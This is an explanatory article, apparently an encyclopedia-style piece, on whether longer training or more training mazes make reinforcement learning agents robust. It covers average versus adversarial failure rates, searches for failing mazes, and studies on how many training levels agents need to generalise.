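# Training budget and number of training mazes as ways to make reinforcement learning agents robust

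## What are training budget, training mazes and failure rates?

Reinforcement learning uses reward to train a computer program, called an agent. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Mazes are a common environment because a computer can generate any number of them and it is easy to check whether the agent reached the goal. A trained agent may reach the goal in nearly every maze and still fail in a few. An agent is robust if it rarely fails across all the mazes it might meet, including the awkward ones. Two obvious ways to make an agent more robust are to train it for longer and to train it on more mazes. Whether either works depends a good deal on how researchers count failures.

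### An agent in a maze

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games built at OpenAI that includes a widely used maze game. The agent controls a mouse that has to find the only piece of cheese in a maze. At every step the agent receives an observation, here a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and picks an action: up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of 10 only for finding the cheese, and no other rewards. An episode is one attempt, from the starting square until the mouse finds the cheese or runs out of time.

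The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In practice it is a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, and most training algorithms give less weight to later rewards. Procgen's standard settings multiply a reward by 0.999 for each step of delay, which gives the agent an incentive to reach the cheese quickly. Cheese found after 100 steps counts for about 9.0, and cheese found after 500 steps counts for about 6.1.

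Training alternates between playing the game and adjusting the network's weights. Cobbe and colleagues ran 256 copies of the game side by side, let the agent take 256 steps in each, and then changed the weights to favour actions that had turned out better than expected. Each round used 65,536 steps, so a full run of 200 million steps had about 3,050 rounds.

Training tries to maximise the mean of R(m) over mazes drawn from D, where D is the distribution of training mazes and R(m) is the agent's expected return on maze m. A maze that appears once in ten thousand episodes has one ten-thousandth of the weight in this mean, so the agent could fail there every time and barely lower it.

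Some failures are also worse than others. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) used 5-by-5 grids with one goal square and one lava square. The agent received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping into the lava, and 0 if it did neither within fifty steps. The paper counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and stepping into the lava as a catastrophe. It reported the share of solved grids and the share of catastrophes separately, whereas a single failure rate would have combined the two kinds of failure.

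### The generator, the training set and the budget

A program called a level generator produces the mazes at random according to fixed rules. Each maze, or level, is one fixed configuration of walls, start and goal. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general technique as making levels by algorithm, with a small number of configuration variables defining each one. In Procgen, a single number, the seed, determines the whole layout.

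Procgen's maze generator uses Kruskal's algorithm on grids from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25. The algorithm starts with walls between all the cells and removes them in random order, but keeps a wall if a path already connects the cells on either side. The finished maze has exactly one route between any two cells.

The training set size, N, is the number of distinct mazes the agent can meet in training. The training budget, T, is the total number of environment steps it takes during training. An experimenter can set the two separately by fixing a list of N seeds, having each episode pick one of them, and stopping the run after any number of steps. Cobbe and colleagues held T at 200 million steps and built training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, so the agent averaged two million steps per level with the smallest set and two thousand with the largest.

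Other researchers have chosen different combinations. In a demonstration in *AMaze* (2024), a maze benchmark, the agent gets up to three million steps on four rotations of one maze, a large budget with almost no variety. *SERA* (2026) uses a fixed set of 7,424 training mazes, each 17 by 17, to train a small language model that writes out a path and earns a reward only if the path works. Its budget is 3,000 training steps, but each step is one update of the network's weights after 128 attempts at each of 256 mazes, or about 98 million attempts in all. Budgets from different papers therefore need converting to a common unit before they can be compared.

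N and T are not fully independent, because an agent cannot train on more mazes than it plays episodes. Kenton and colleagues were well below this limit, since they trained their grid agents for a million episodes on at most 1,000 grids. The limit matters in domain randomisation, where the generator supplies a new maze for every episode. Longer training then also means more mazes, so if the agent improves, it is unclear whether the extra practice or the extra variety caused the improvement. A fixed training set lets an experimenter change one while keeping the other constant.

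Increasing the training budget T takes more compute. Cobbe and colleagues report that a 200-million-step run on one Procgen game took about 24 GPU hours and 60 CPU hours, and they estimate about 3 GPU hours for a 25-million-step run on the easier version. Where a generator exists, adding more maze seeds takes almost no extra compute in itself, though the agent may need more steps to learn the additional mazes.

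### Held-out mazes and the generalisation gap

When the number of training mazes, N, is small, an agent can score well by memorising routes. Researchers therefore test it on held-out mazes, which come from the same generator but were not used in training. Kenton and colleagues used separate sets of mazes for training and testing. In Procgen's protocol, test levels are drawn from the generator's full output, which includes the few hundred training levels, but these make up a negligible share.

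The generalisation gap is performance on the training mazes minus performance on held-out ones. An agent that solves 99% of its training mazes and 80% of new ones has a gap of 19 percentage points. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the gap this way and recommends it as a supplement to test performance, not a replacement, because an agent that acts at random does equally badly on both sets and so has a gap of about zero. For the Procgen benchmark, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with the picture masked out to measure what score is available without any skill. In the harder version of the maze game, the blind agent averaged 4 points out of 10, which means it reached the cheese in roughly two mazes out of five, and its generalisation gap would also be about zero.

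How small N can be depends on what the designer builds into the agent. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) states that without enough structure and prior information, generalising from only a few configurations is impossible. If the cheese sits in the top right corner of every training maze, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right corner" earn the same reward, so the training data doesn't favour either one.

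### Three ways to count failures

The gap is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't show which mazes the agent fails on. Identifying them requires a failure rate for each maze. Let f(m) be the probability that the agent fails on maze m, allowing for any randomness in its moves.

The average failure rate, F(D), is the mean of f(m) over mazes drawn at random from the generator D. To estimate it, one runs the agent on a sample of these mazes and calculates the fraction of runs that fail.

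The adversarial failure rate, F(S), is the mean of f(m) over the mazes returned by S, a search for mazes on which the agent does badly. It differs from the non-adversarial failure rate only in the source of the mazes. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues) searched maze layouts this way and found that agents with very good average performance failed on simple mazes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate problems, and warns that ordinary random testing can miss failures entirely.

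Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, is here an agent's average result on the α per cent of mazes where it does worst, out of a large random sample. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) proposed it for this field in *No Regrets* because the usual alternative, a handful of hand-designed test mazes, is arbitrary. They run the agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable mazes, select the worst α per cent, then run it again on those and report its average success. At α = 100%, this is the plain average. In their robot navigation task, training methods that scored about the same at α = 100% differed when α was small, so the choice of measure changed the agents' ranking. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) uses the same test.

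The second run matters because some mazes land among the worst only through bad luck, and scoring them on the same unlucky episodes makes the agent look worse than it is. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives the size of this error for an agent that succeeds half the time on each of 2,000 levels. With four episodes per level, the agent fails every episode on about 6% of levels and succeeds only once on another 25%. Its average success rate over the worst quarter of levels is therefore 0.19, although its true rate is 0.5. Ranking levels on one set of episodes and scoring them on another removes the bias.

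### An agent that fails on 1% of mazes

Suppose an agent plays 10,000 mazes from the generator and fails on 100 of them. Its average failure rate, the chance that it fails on the next random maze, is 1%. Now suppose a search returns only mazes from those 100. The agent fails on nearly every one, or on all of them if its moves have no randomness. Its adversarial failure rate, the chance that it fails on a maze picked by someone who wants it to fail, is close to 100%.

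Let p be the share of random mazes in the bad group, f₁ the agent's failure rate inside that group and f₂ its failure rate everywhere else. Then

F(D) = p·f₁ + (1 − p)·f₂,

while a search that stays inside the group gives F(S) = f₁. More training can shrink p and leave f₁ exactly where it was. The table compares three imaginary agents. Agent A is the one just described. Agent B is the same agent after further training, and now fails on 10 mazes in 10,000. Agent C has no bad mazes but makes a fatal slip in 1% of its episodes, whatever the maze.

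| Agent | Average failure rate | Failure rate on its worst 1% of mazes | Failure rate on mazes a successful search returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 1% |

B's average failure rate is a tenth of A's, but their adversarial failure rates are the same. A and C have the same average failure rate, but C fails no more than 1% of the time on any maze. The failure rate over the worst 1% of mazes is lower for B than for A, but only because B's bad group of mazes is smaller than 1% of the total. Over the worst 0.1% of mazes, B still fails every time.

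B is still a real improvement over A, because its failures are harder to find. A search that draws random mazes until the agent fails would need about 100 draws per failure against A and about 1,000 against B. If the search is limited to 200 draws, it will usually find nothing against B, and the measured adversarial failure rate will drop even though the ten bad mazes are still there. An adversarial failure rate therefore depends on the search method and the effort put into it, and a low rate may mean that the agent is robust or that the search was weak. Random testing has a similar weakness, since it takes many more test runs to show that a rare failure has gone than to show that an average has changed.

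### Which mazes a search may use

The first limit on the search is that the maze must have a solution. Rutherford and colleagues note that an adversary rewarded only for making the agent score badly often produces unsolvable levels. Ordinary generators can produce them too. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game were solvable, but if an agent fails on only 1% of levels, the unsolvable ones could account for many of the failures. Kruskal's algorithm avoids this problem in the maze game because it connects every cell.

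It also matters whether the generator could have produced the maze on which the agent fails. Procgen's generator can produce a winding 25-by-25 maze with one long corridor, though such a maze may be very unlikely. Failure on it is a rare failure in the strict sense. It adds slightly to the average failure rate, and a larger N or T gives the agent some chance of meeting similar mazes in training. The generator cannot produce a maze with a loop or a 40-by-40 maze, so failures on those don't affect the average, and generating more training mazes will never include one.

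Two training methods can perform about equally on one side of this line and differently on the other. Gilewicz and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots on random terrain, then tested them on more random terrain and on structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, from families that none of the training methods used. They call the structured terrain "held-out", a looser use of the term than the one above. One of the robots solved 61.6% of the random levels when trained with one method and 62.3% with another, but 38.6% and 45.8% of the structured levels.

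Building a maze to defeat the agent is also different from tampering with what the agent observes. An attacker who alters a few pixels so that the network responds to a wall as if it were a passage has changed the observation but not the maze. A faulty sensor can do the same by accident. In an adversarial maze, the observation is accurate and the rules are the usual ones, but the walls, start and goal are in positions where this agent does badly. In the grids of Kenton and colleagues, for example, the rewards and rules of movement are always the same, and only the initial layout differs.

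## How can an agent that does well on average fail on simple mazes?

In work presented at a machine learning workshop in May 2019, Ruderman and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in a 3D navigation task. The agent sees a maze made by a level generator in first person and has to explore until it finds a goal. Agents trained by reinforcement learning had by then matched human performance on this task, on average. The search still found mazes where such agents failed to reach the goal, and some of these mazes were surprisingly simple.

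### Searching for a maze step by step

*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), an article from the AI company DeepMind, describes the method as derivative-free optimisation that directly minimises the agent's expected reward. Ordinary training uses derivatives, which give the effect of a tiny change in each of the network's weights. A maze can't be changed by a tiny amount, because a wall is either there or not, so the search has to change the maze, run the agent in it and see whether the agent does worse.

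In its simplest form, a search of this kind goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of mazes from the generator, run the agent several times in each, and keep the maze with the lowest average reward.
2. Make copies of that maze and move a few walls in each copy, throwing out any copy that has no route to the goal.
3. Run the agent in the copies, and keep whichever maze, old or new, has the lowest average reward.
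4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the agent nearly always fails or the computing budget runs out.

Training maximises the average return over all the generator's mazes, while the search looks for a maze with the lowest possible return, however rare that maze is.

A search that changes a maze in small steps can find mazes that random sampling would almost never produce. For example, an agent might always fail when five features of a layout occur together, and the generator might produce each feature independently in one maze out of ten. Only one random maze in 100,000 would then have all five. If each feature also makes the agent slightly more likely to fail, a search could start from a maze with none of them, redraw one feature at a time, and keep a change whenever the agent does worse. It would reach the full combination after about 114 redraws on average. Measuring the failure rate would take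 several episodes per redraw, but the total would still be far below 100,000.

The saving depends on partial failures, which guide the search. If the five features did no harm until all of them were present, the search would do no better than chance. Uesato and colleagues had this problem with agents that rarely failed, so they trained a separate network to predict failures.

### What the DeepMind search found

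Kohli and colleagues report that they almost never saw a map on which the agent was likely to fail when they sampled maps randomly, but the search showed that such maps exist. On most maps the agents rarely failed, but on a few they failed almost every time. They therefore resemble the imaginary agents A and B of the previous section more than agent C, whose failures were spread evenly over all mazes.

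A search that only tries to make the agent fail might produce very hard mazes, and failing on those would not be surprising. The DeepMind researchers therefore simplified the mazes they had found by removing walls. The agent's failure probability stayed high even after they had removed many walls. This makes it unlikely that the agent failed only because the mazes had long routes or many dead ends. It also suggests that the failures did not depend on one exact arrangement of walls.

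Ruderman and colleagues also found that mazes discovered by searching for one agent's failures often defeated other agents, including some with significantly different neural network architectures. This suggests a common cause, since failures peculiar to one agent should rarely transfer to another. The most obvious candidate is the distribution of training mazes. Shared failures also make a second agent less useful as a backup. Two agents that each fail on 1% of mazes would both fail on only 0.01% if their failures were independent, but on the full 1% if they failed on the same mazes.

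The abstract of the study calls these "catastrophic failures", although the agent merely fails to reach the goal and does nothing dangerous.

The abstract and the DeepMind article are good evidence that agents with human-level average performance can fail on simple mazes, but they don't show whether more training mazes or a larger training budget would have removed the failures. Neither gives the figures needed to judge these two remedies: the average and adversarial failure rates, the training budgets and training set sizes, the number of search steps, the compute used, and any result from adding failing mazes to the training set.

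### Simple mazes can be unfamiliar ones

Ruderman and colleagues asked whether biases in the distribution of training mazes lead agents to fail on simple mazes. A person calls a maze simple if it has few walls and an obvious route. The agent's performance depends more on whether the maze resembles the ones it trained on, and a generator may rarely produce simple mazes.

Suppose a generator fills a 16-by-16 grid by flipping a fair coin for each cell, with heads for a wall and tails for an empty space. The average grid has 128 walls, with a standard deviation of 8. A grid with 64 walls or fewer is at least eight standard deviations below the average and occurs less than once in a million billion draws. An agent could train on this generator's mazes for any practical length of time and never see a fairly open room.

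For example, suppose an agent trains on mazes with exactly one route between any two cells, like those of the Procgen maze game, and learns to always keep a wall on its left. This rule eventually leads it through every cell of such a maze, so it always finds the goal if it has enough time. Removing some of the walls can leave the goal in an open space, away from any wall. The maze is then easier for a person, but the agent keeps following the walls and never reaches the goal.

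More training steps or more mazes would not expose this agent's flaw, because it already succeeds on every maze the generator can produce. The extra training might teach it quicker routes, and a better rule might emerge as a result, but it would not specifically favour a rule that also works in open spaces. That would require a different generator, one that produces open spaces. Real agents are harder to diagnose because their rules are spread over the weights of a network and nobody can simply read them off.

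### Collecting mazes of many kinds

In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) later searched for a large collection of mazes in which one trained agent behaved in as many different ways as possible, from reaching the goal quickly to never reaching it.

The agent was trained with ACCEL, a method whose curriculum creates new mazes as the agent learns. Because ACCEL agents vary a great deal from one training run to the next, Bhatt and colleagues tested four of them on three hand-designed mazes from the original ACCEL work and kept the best. It reached the goal every time in all three mazes, a perfect result by the usual standard of testing on a few hand-designed mazes.

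The new mazes were 16-by-16 grids of walls and empty cells. The agent saw only a 5-by-5 area around itself and could step forward or turn. The start and the goal were always the two empty cells furthest apart. The agent had 648 steps to reach the goal, enough for an optimal agent to finish any maze of this size.

The researchers organised the mazes they collected in a table, which they call an archive. One axis was the number of walls, and the other was the average length of the agent's path over 50 episodes, with 648 standing for failure. The table had 256 × 162 cells (41,472 in all), each of which could hold one maze. The basic search, an existing algorithm called MAP-Elites, started with 100 random grids. It then repeatedly picked a maze from the table, set ten randomly chosen squares to random values, and ran the agent in the new maze. That maze went into the table if it was solvable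 and its cell did not yet hold a solvable maze.

This search rewarded solvable mazes that differed from those already in the table, whereas the DeepMind search rewarded failure. Failures entered the table because a path length of 648 was one end of an axis the search was designed to fill. The share of failures in the finished table would not be an estimate of the agent's average failure rate, because the search deliberately spreads mazes across the table, however rare they would be in a random sample.

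Running the agent 50 times in every candidate maze is expensive, so Bhatt and colleagues added a surrogate, a neural network that predicts the agent's behaviour from the layout. It first predicts how often the agent will visit each square, and then uses this map of visits to predict the path length. Each round of the search had three stages:

1. MAP-Elites ran for 10,000 iterations of 150 mazes on the surrogate's predictions alone, which makes 1.5 million candidate mazes without a single run of the real agent.
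2. The researchers' program divided the resulting table into blocks of 8 by 6 cells, picked one maze at random from each block that had any, and ran the real agent in those.
3. The surrogate trained on the new results, and the next round began.

With the surrogate, the search needed about 34,000 evaluated mazes, or 1.7 million episodes, to match the final score that MAP-Elites alone reached after 100,000 mazes, or five million episodes. By the end of its runs, the surrogate search had filled about 40% of the table, with about 16,400 solvable mazes. Random generation did significantly worse than either search. However, the surrogate did not save time here. Full runs took around 30 hours and retrained the surrogate about 220 times. Versions without the block-by-block selection took four to five hours and retrained it only six or seven times. The method makes more sense where each simulation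 is slow.

The surrogate's predictions for individual mazes were also poor. When Bhatt and colleagues checked a batch of them against the real agent, only 4.6% of the mazes landed in or near the predicted cell of the table. Long paths were especially hard to predict, and the researchers suspect that when paths are long, a small change to the layout can greatly alter the agent's behaviour. The surrogate could therefore suggest mazes to test, but the researchers still had to run the real agent on them.

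The agent failed on one maze that a person would find easier than another maze it solved. The easier maze had very few walls, but the agent got stuck in the top half and didn't find the goal in time. The maze it solved was cluttered and had several dead ends. The time limit of 648 steps doesn't explain the failure, because an agent with a view five squares wide could sweep an empty grid of this size in under 100 steps.

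These two examples come from one agent, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are. But they show that the DeepMind result was not limited to 3D mazes or to the agents of 2019. This agent was trained with a newer method designed to produce generally capable agents, and Bhatt and colleagues had picked it as the best of four. It got three perfect scores on hand-made mazes but still failed in a nearly empty room.

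### Are these mazes fair tests?

A critic could call the test rigged if the generator would almost never produce the mazes that a search finds. Failing on such rare mazes would barely affect the average failure rate.

However, the improbability of a single maze is a weak argument. The coin-tossing generator can produce 2²⁵⁶ different grids, about 10⁷⁷, and all of them are equally improbable, including the ordinary test mazes on which the agent succeeds. The average failure rate depends on the combined probability of all the mazes on which the agent fails, and a search that returns a few examples does not measure that. The DeepMind researchers' experience with random sampling suggests that the combined probability was very small for their agents.

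Even the CVaR test, which uses 10,000 random mazes, can easily miss a group that small. If the agent fails on one maze in 100,000, the sample will contain no failing maze about nine times out of ten, and the agent will then look perfect even on the worst mazes in the sample.

A search for failures can stay within the training distribution. Uesato and colleagues ran such a search with a simulated racing car, where the shape of the track corresponds to the layout of the maze. They drew a batch of tracks from the generator, used their failure predictor to pick the one that looked most dangerous, and ran the agent on it, repeating this until the car hit a wall. This found crashes much faster than random testing did. Because the search could only choose among tracks from the generator, and not construct its own, the objection that the test uses impossible situations does not apply to these failures.

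Once walls are removed, a maze is no longer guaranteed to be one its generator could produce. In a Procgen maze, for example, removing any inner wall creates a loop, which the generator never produces. Other generators allow loops, so a maze with walls removed might still belong to their distribution. A failure is easier to understand in a simplified maze, but it may no longer show that the agent would fail on any maze the generator produces.

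Kohli and colleagues defend the searches on practical grounds. In some uses a single mistake can have large consequences, so even a very small probability of failure is unacceptable, and it is better to find the failure in a controlled setting than after deployment. They stress that failures can also arise without an adversary, when an agent has not generalised. A search is a quick way to find them.

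Ruderman and colleagues treat the search mainly as a way to diagnose agents. A failing maze shows a way in which an agent with a good average score has not generalised, which may help researchers identify what the training distribution lacks. For this purpose, it hardly matters how often the generator would have produced the maze.

Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a household robot, which has to work in any customer's home, not just those where its makers tested it. If it failed in one home layout out of 100,000, its average performance would look excellent, but ten of every million customers would own a robot that did not work. Because a customer's layout stays the same from day to day, the robot would keep failing in those homes.

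These arguments are stronger for a robot than for a maze game, where a failure does no harm. They are also stronger when the real world might differ from the generator, because the generator's probabilities are then a poor guide to how often a situation will occur. A developer who trusts the generator and can tolerate an occasional failure has good reason to care mostly about average performance.

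A search for failures can also be too weak to find them. Kohli and colleagues cite image classifiers that looked robust under weak attacks but misclassified essentially every image under stronger ones.

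## Does training on more mazes reduce failures on unseen ones?

Since 2018, several research groups have measured how failures on held-out mazes change as the training set grows, mostly with a fixed training budget. More mazes usually lowered the average failure rate, in one case from about a third to under 1%. But the point at which adding mazes stopped helping has ranged from about a hundred mazes to more than a hundred thousand.

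### Agents that memorise their mazes

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on small grids containing two objects worth +1 each, two worth −1 each, and a key worth 0.1 that ended the episode when picked up, so the best possible score was 2.1. An agent that had not picked up the key after 200 steps lost a point. The easiest grids were empty 9-by-9 rooms, and the hardest were 13-by-13 grids with inner walls that formed tunnels.

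The training sets had 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, and training ran for up to about a billion steps. With every training set, the best agents reached the top score on their training mazes, but their scores on new mazes were very different. In the empty rooms, agents with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, averaged −0.1 on new rooms after training on 10 rooms, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

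One agent trained on ten tunnel mazes stayed in one corner of a new maze until time ran out. It did no better in one of its own training mazes when the researchers moved its starting square, so it had apparently learned routes rather than how to find its way around. Smaller disturbances did not reveal this. When the program randomly repeated the agent's previous move a quarter of the time, the agent returned to its route and still got the full score.

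Zhang and colleagues tested how much an agent could memorise by randomly assigning rewards to the objects in each training maze. Each object's reward was equally likely to be positive or negative, and it stayed fixed for that maze. The agent could not use a general rule to decide which objects to collect, so it had to remember each maze separately. Agents still scored 2.0 on their training mazes when there were 1,000 of them and 1.2 when there were 10,000, but they scored about −0.1 on new mazes.

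Agents can therefore still memorise a training set of 1,000 mazes. Yet when the rewards followed a consistent rule, the same kind of network trained on 1,000 empty rooms did almost perfectly in new ones. Agents can start to generalise long before the training set becomes too large to memorise, and the number of mazes they need depends on more than the size of the network.

### How many levels close the gap?

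In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured this more finely with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past deadly obstacles to reach a coin. They trained each agent for 256 million steps, either on a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply in which almost every episode had a new level.

They repeated the experiment with RandomMazes, a game with mazes of up to 25 by 25. The later Procgen maze game uses the same maze algorithm and similar sizes. The agent sees only the 9-by-9 patch around it and has 500 steps to find the goal. It has to remember where it has been, so its network includes an LSTM, a memory component. The table gives the percentage of episodes that failed in each game, for the larger of the two networks tested on CoinRun.

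| Training levels | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | RandomMazes, training mazes | RandomMazes, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 33.4% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 15.2% | 7.9% | 31.9% |
| 4,000 | 2.3% | 4.1% | 7.1% | 22.2% |
| 16,000 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| 64,000 | – | – | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| 256,000 | – | – | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Unlimited | 1.9% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

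In CoinRun, the generalisation gap had almost disappeared by 16,000 levels. In RandomMazes, it was still about 12 percentage points with 16,000 mazes and fell to about one point only with 64,000. With the same number of training steps, an agent trained on 256,000 mazes failed on new mazes about one-fortieth as often as an agent trained on 1,000.

Once an agent fails as often on its training mazes as on new ones, a lack of variety in the training mazes is no longer the obvious explanation for the remaining failures. The agent may need more training or a better network, or some mazes may be too large to search in 500 steps through a 9-by-9 window. In CoinRun, for example, the smaller network was too weak. It failed on 10.0% of new levels even with an unlimited supply of training levels, while the larger network failed on 1.7%. With only 2,000 training levels, the larger network still did slightly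 better than the smaller one did with an unlimited supply.

Adding levels can still improve scores after the gap between training and new levels has nearly closed, so a small gap alone is not a good reason to stop adding them. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins per level, agents trained on 6,400 levels for two billion steps averaged 11.7 points on those levels and 11.4 on new ones. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the averages rose to 16.0 and 15.9.

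Agents did better on their training levels when they had more of them to learn, even though a larger training set is usually harder to fit in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set acts as an implicit curriculum because it is more likely to teach skills that carry over from one training level to another.

The Procgen study of 2019 found the same pattern in many of its games. As an extreme case, Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate agent on a single hard level from each of eight games, including the maze game. After 200 million steps, the agents had an average return of zero because they never found the reward they needed to learn from. A larger set of levels would normally include some that an agent can solve by luck.

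Agents in the Procgen study overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between performance on training levels and unseen ones took as many as 10,000 training levels. For routine comparisons, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on only 500 levels, which is near the point where generalisation begins. Large gaps are therefore normal under that protocol, and they don't show how the same agent would perform if trained on more levels.

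### Two studies that levelled off at 100

Some navigation studies found that improvement stopped much earlier. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, used DeepMind Lab, a simulator that shows the agent a 3D maze in first person. They generated 1,100 random maps, trained agents on up to 1,000 of them and kept 100 for testing. Average reward on the test maps rose sharply when the training set grew from 10 maps to 100, but did not increase significantly with 500 or 1,000 maps.

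The agents had not mastered the task by then. An episode lasted 1,200 steps, and each time the agent reached the goal, the simulator put it back in the maze with the goal in the same place. An agent that remembered the goal's position should have found it faster the second time. Agents trained and tested on a single map did, but agents tested on new maps were no faster the second time than the first.

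Dhiman and colleagues also trained an agent on 1,000 maps and tested it in two very simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal. It took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in one and 42.6% in the other, which is no better than chance. They suggest that the agents had learned an average way of exploring, which 100 maps were enough to teach and more maps of the same kind did not improve. If that is right, the curve flattened because this agent and training method had reached their limit, and a flat curve alone is weak evidence of how well the agent can navigate.

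The plateau is less certain in a later study of robot navigation, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross a field of cylinders using a laser scanner. They set aside 50 of their 300 obstacle courses for testing. The robot crossed 43% of the test courses after training on 5 courses, 54% after 10, 65% after 50, 72% after 100 and 74% after 250. The generalisation gap shrank from about 56 percentage points with 5 training courses to 15 with 100. They concluded that the gap levels off at around 100 courses.

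Only about 29 of the 41 points by which the gap shrank came from better performance on new courses. The other 12 or so came from worse performance on the training courses, where the figures imply that success fell from about 99% to 87% as their number rose from 5 to 100.

The step from 100 to 250 courses is also too small to show much. Success rose by 18 points when the number of courses grew tenfold, from 10 to 100. At the same rate, going from 100 to 250 would add about 7 points. The measured gain was 2 points, but each figure is an average of three training runs, and the runs with 100 courses had a standard deviation of 6 points. Success may have stopped rising or continued to rise slowly. The robots still failed on more than a quarter of the new courses, so it would be risky to conclude from this experiment that they need only 100 training courses.

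### Why the numbers differ so much

The mazes account for some of the difference. In an empty room, only the positions of the objects and the agent vary, and a rule such as "walk towards the red diamond" works everywhere. Tunnels add dead ends, detours and junctions, and the agent needs to see enough combinations of these to learn what they have in common. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the empty rooms needed about 100 training levels and the tunnels more than 1,000. Even 100 seems too few for the rooms, since their agents averaged only 1.2 out of 2.1 on new rooms after training on that many.

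The agent's view of the maze also matters. Procgen's maze game and RandomMazes have similar layouts, and their agents trained for similar numbers of steps, but the Procgen agent sees the whole maze and the RandomMazes agent sees only part of it. No Procgen game needed more than about 10,000 levels to close the gap, whereas RandomMazes still had a large gap at 16,000. An agent with a partial view has to learn to use its memory as well as to find a route. The CoinRun researchers were unsure whether LSTMs were well suited to this, and thought a different kind of memory might generalise from fewer mazes.

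Some networks also have built-in assumptions that help them generalize to new rooms. A convolutional network handles an object in much the same way wherever it appears, whereas a fully connected network has separate weights for every position and has to learn about the same object again in each part of the room. After training on 1,000 empty rooms, Zhang and colleagues' fully connected agents averaged 1.6 in new rooms and their convolutional agents averaged 2.0, although both had near-perfect training scores.

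Finally, the size of the gap can depend on how the agent chooses its moves during testing. In *Heist*, a Procgen game, the agent collects keys and opens locks in a maze. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports that the same trained *Heist* agents, tested on the same levels, had a gap of 3.94 points when they chose moves at random according to the network's probabilities, but 2.62 when they always took the most probable move. If a study treats the gap as closed once it falls below a fixed size, this setting could therefore change its estimate of how many training levels are needed to close the gap.

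Because of these differences, a training set size such as 100 or 10,000 doesn't transfer from one task to another. A developer has to train agents on sets of several sizes and plot the curve for their own task.

### More levels or more kinds of task?

Each training set discussed so far contains levels of one game, drawn from one generator. Recent work with agents built on language models has varied both the number of configurations within a task and the number of different tasks.

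In *DeliveryGym* (2026), agents plan delivery shifts in simulated cities. Enlarging the pool of possible tasks in one city from 200 to 144,000, with the same amount of training, raised the agents' income by 47%. Training on eight city maps instead of one raised it by 61%. The last enlargement of the task pool, from 3,200 to 144,000, added 11%. That pool was 45 times larger, but the agents saw far less extra variety than that because training used only 2,400 episodes. If each episode drew its task at random, an agent would have met about 1,700 different tasks from the smaller pool and nearly 2,400 from the larger one.

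*Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar curve for language-model agents that use software tools. Their average score on four kinds of test rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. Most of the improvement came within the first 500 environments, with smaller gains after that.

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 types of environment for agents that work from images, then increased the number of types while keeping total compute fixed. Performance did not rise steadily, and it sometimes fell as they added types. In a related experiment, they compared agents that each trained on a single environment with one agent that trained on all of them together. The joint agent scored 10.7% lower when the environments were shown as images, but only 1.3% lower when the same environments were described in text.

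Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to conflicts in training, where an adjustment that helps in one environment hurts in another. They also found redundant environments, which taught the agent little that it had not learned elsewhere. Conflict should be a smaller problem for mazes from a single generator, because the rules and the goal stay the same. Redundancy is a real possibility, since later mazes may look much like earlier ones.

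### Fifty thousand Super Mario levels

*Stack more levels* (Arimura, Li and Togelius, 2026) tested whether training on more levels of *Super Mario Bros.* would let an agent win new ones without a simulator for planning its moves. Programs with such a simulator already play the game well, but agents without one often do well only on the levels they trained on.

The researchers used a level generator to build training sets of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 levels, and tested the agents on 1,000 held-out levels. They trained agents with three styles of play. All agents earned a point for each new stretch of 16 tiles and five points for finishing the level. The "runner" earned nothing else, the "killer" got 2.5 points for each enemy it defeated, up to a limit, and the "collector" got 2.5 points for each coin or power-up. Every agent trained for the same total number of steps. The table shows the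 share of held-out levels that each agent won.

| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |
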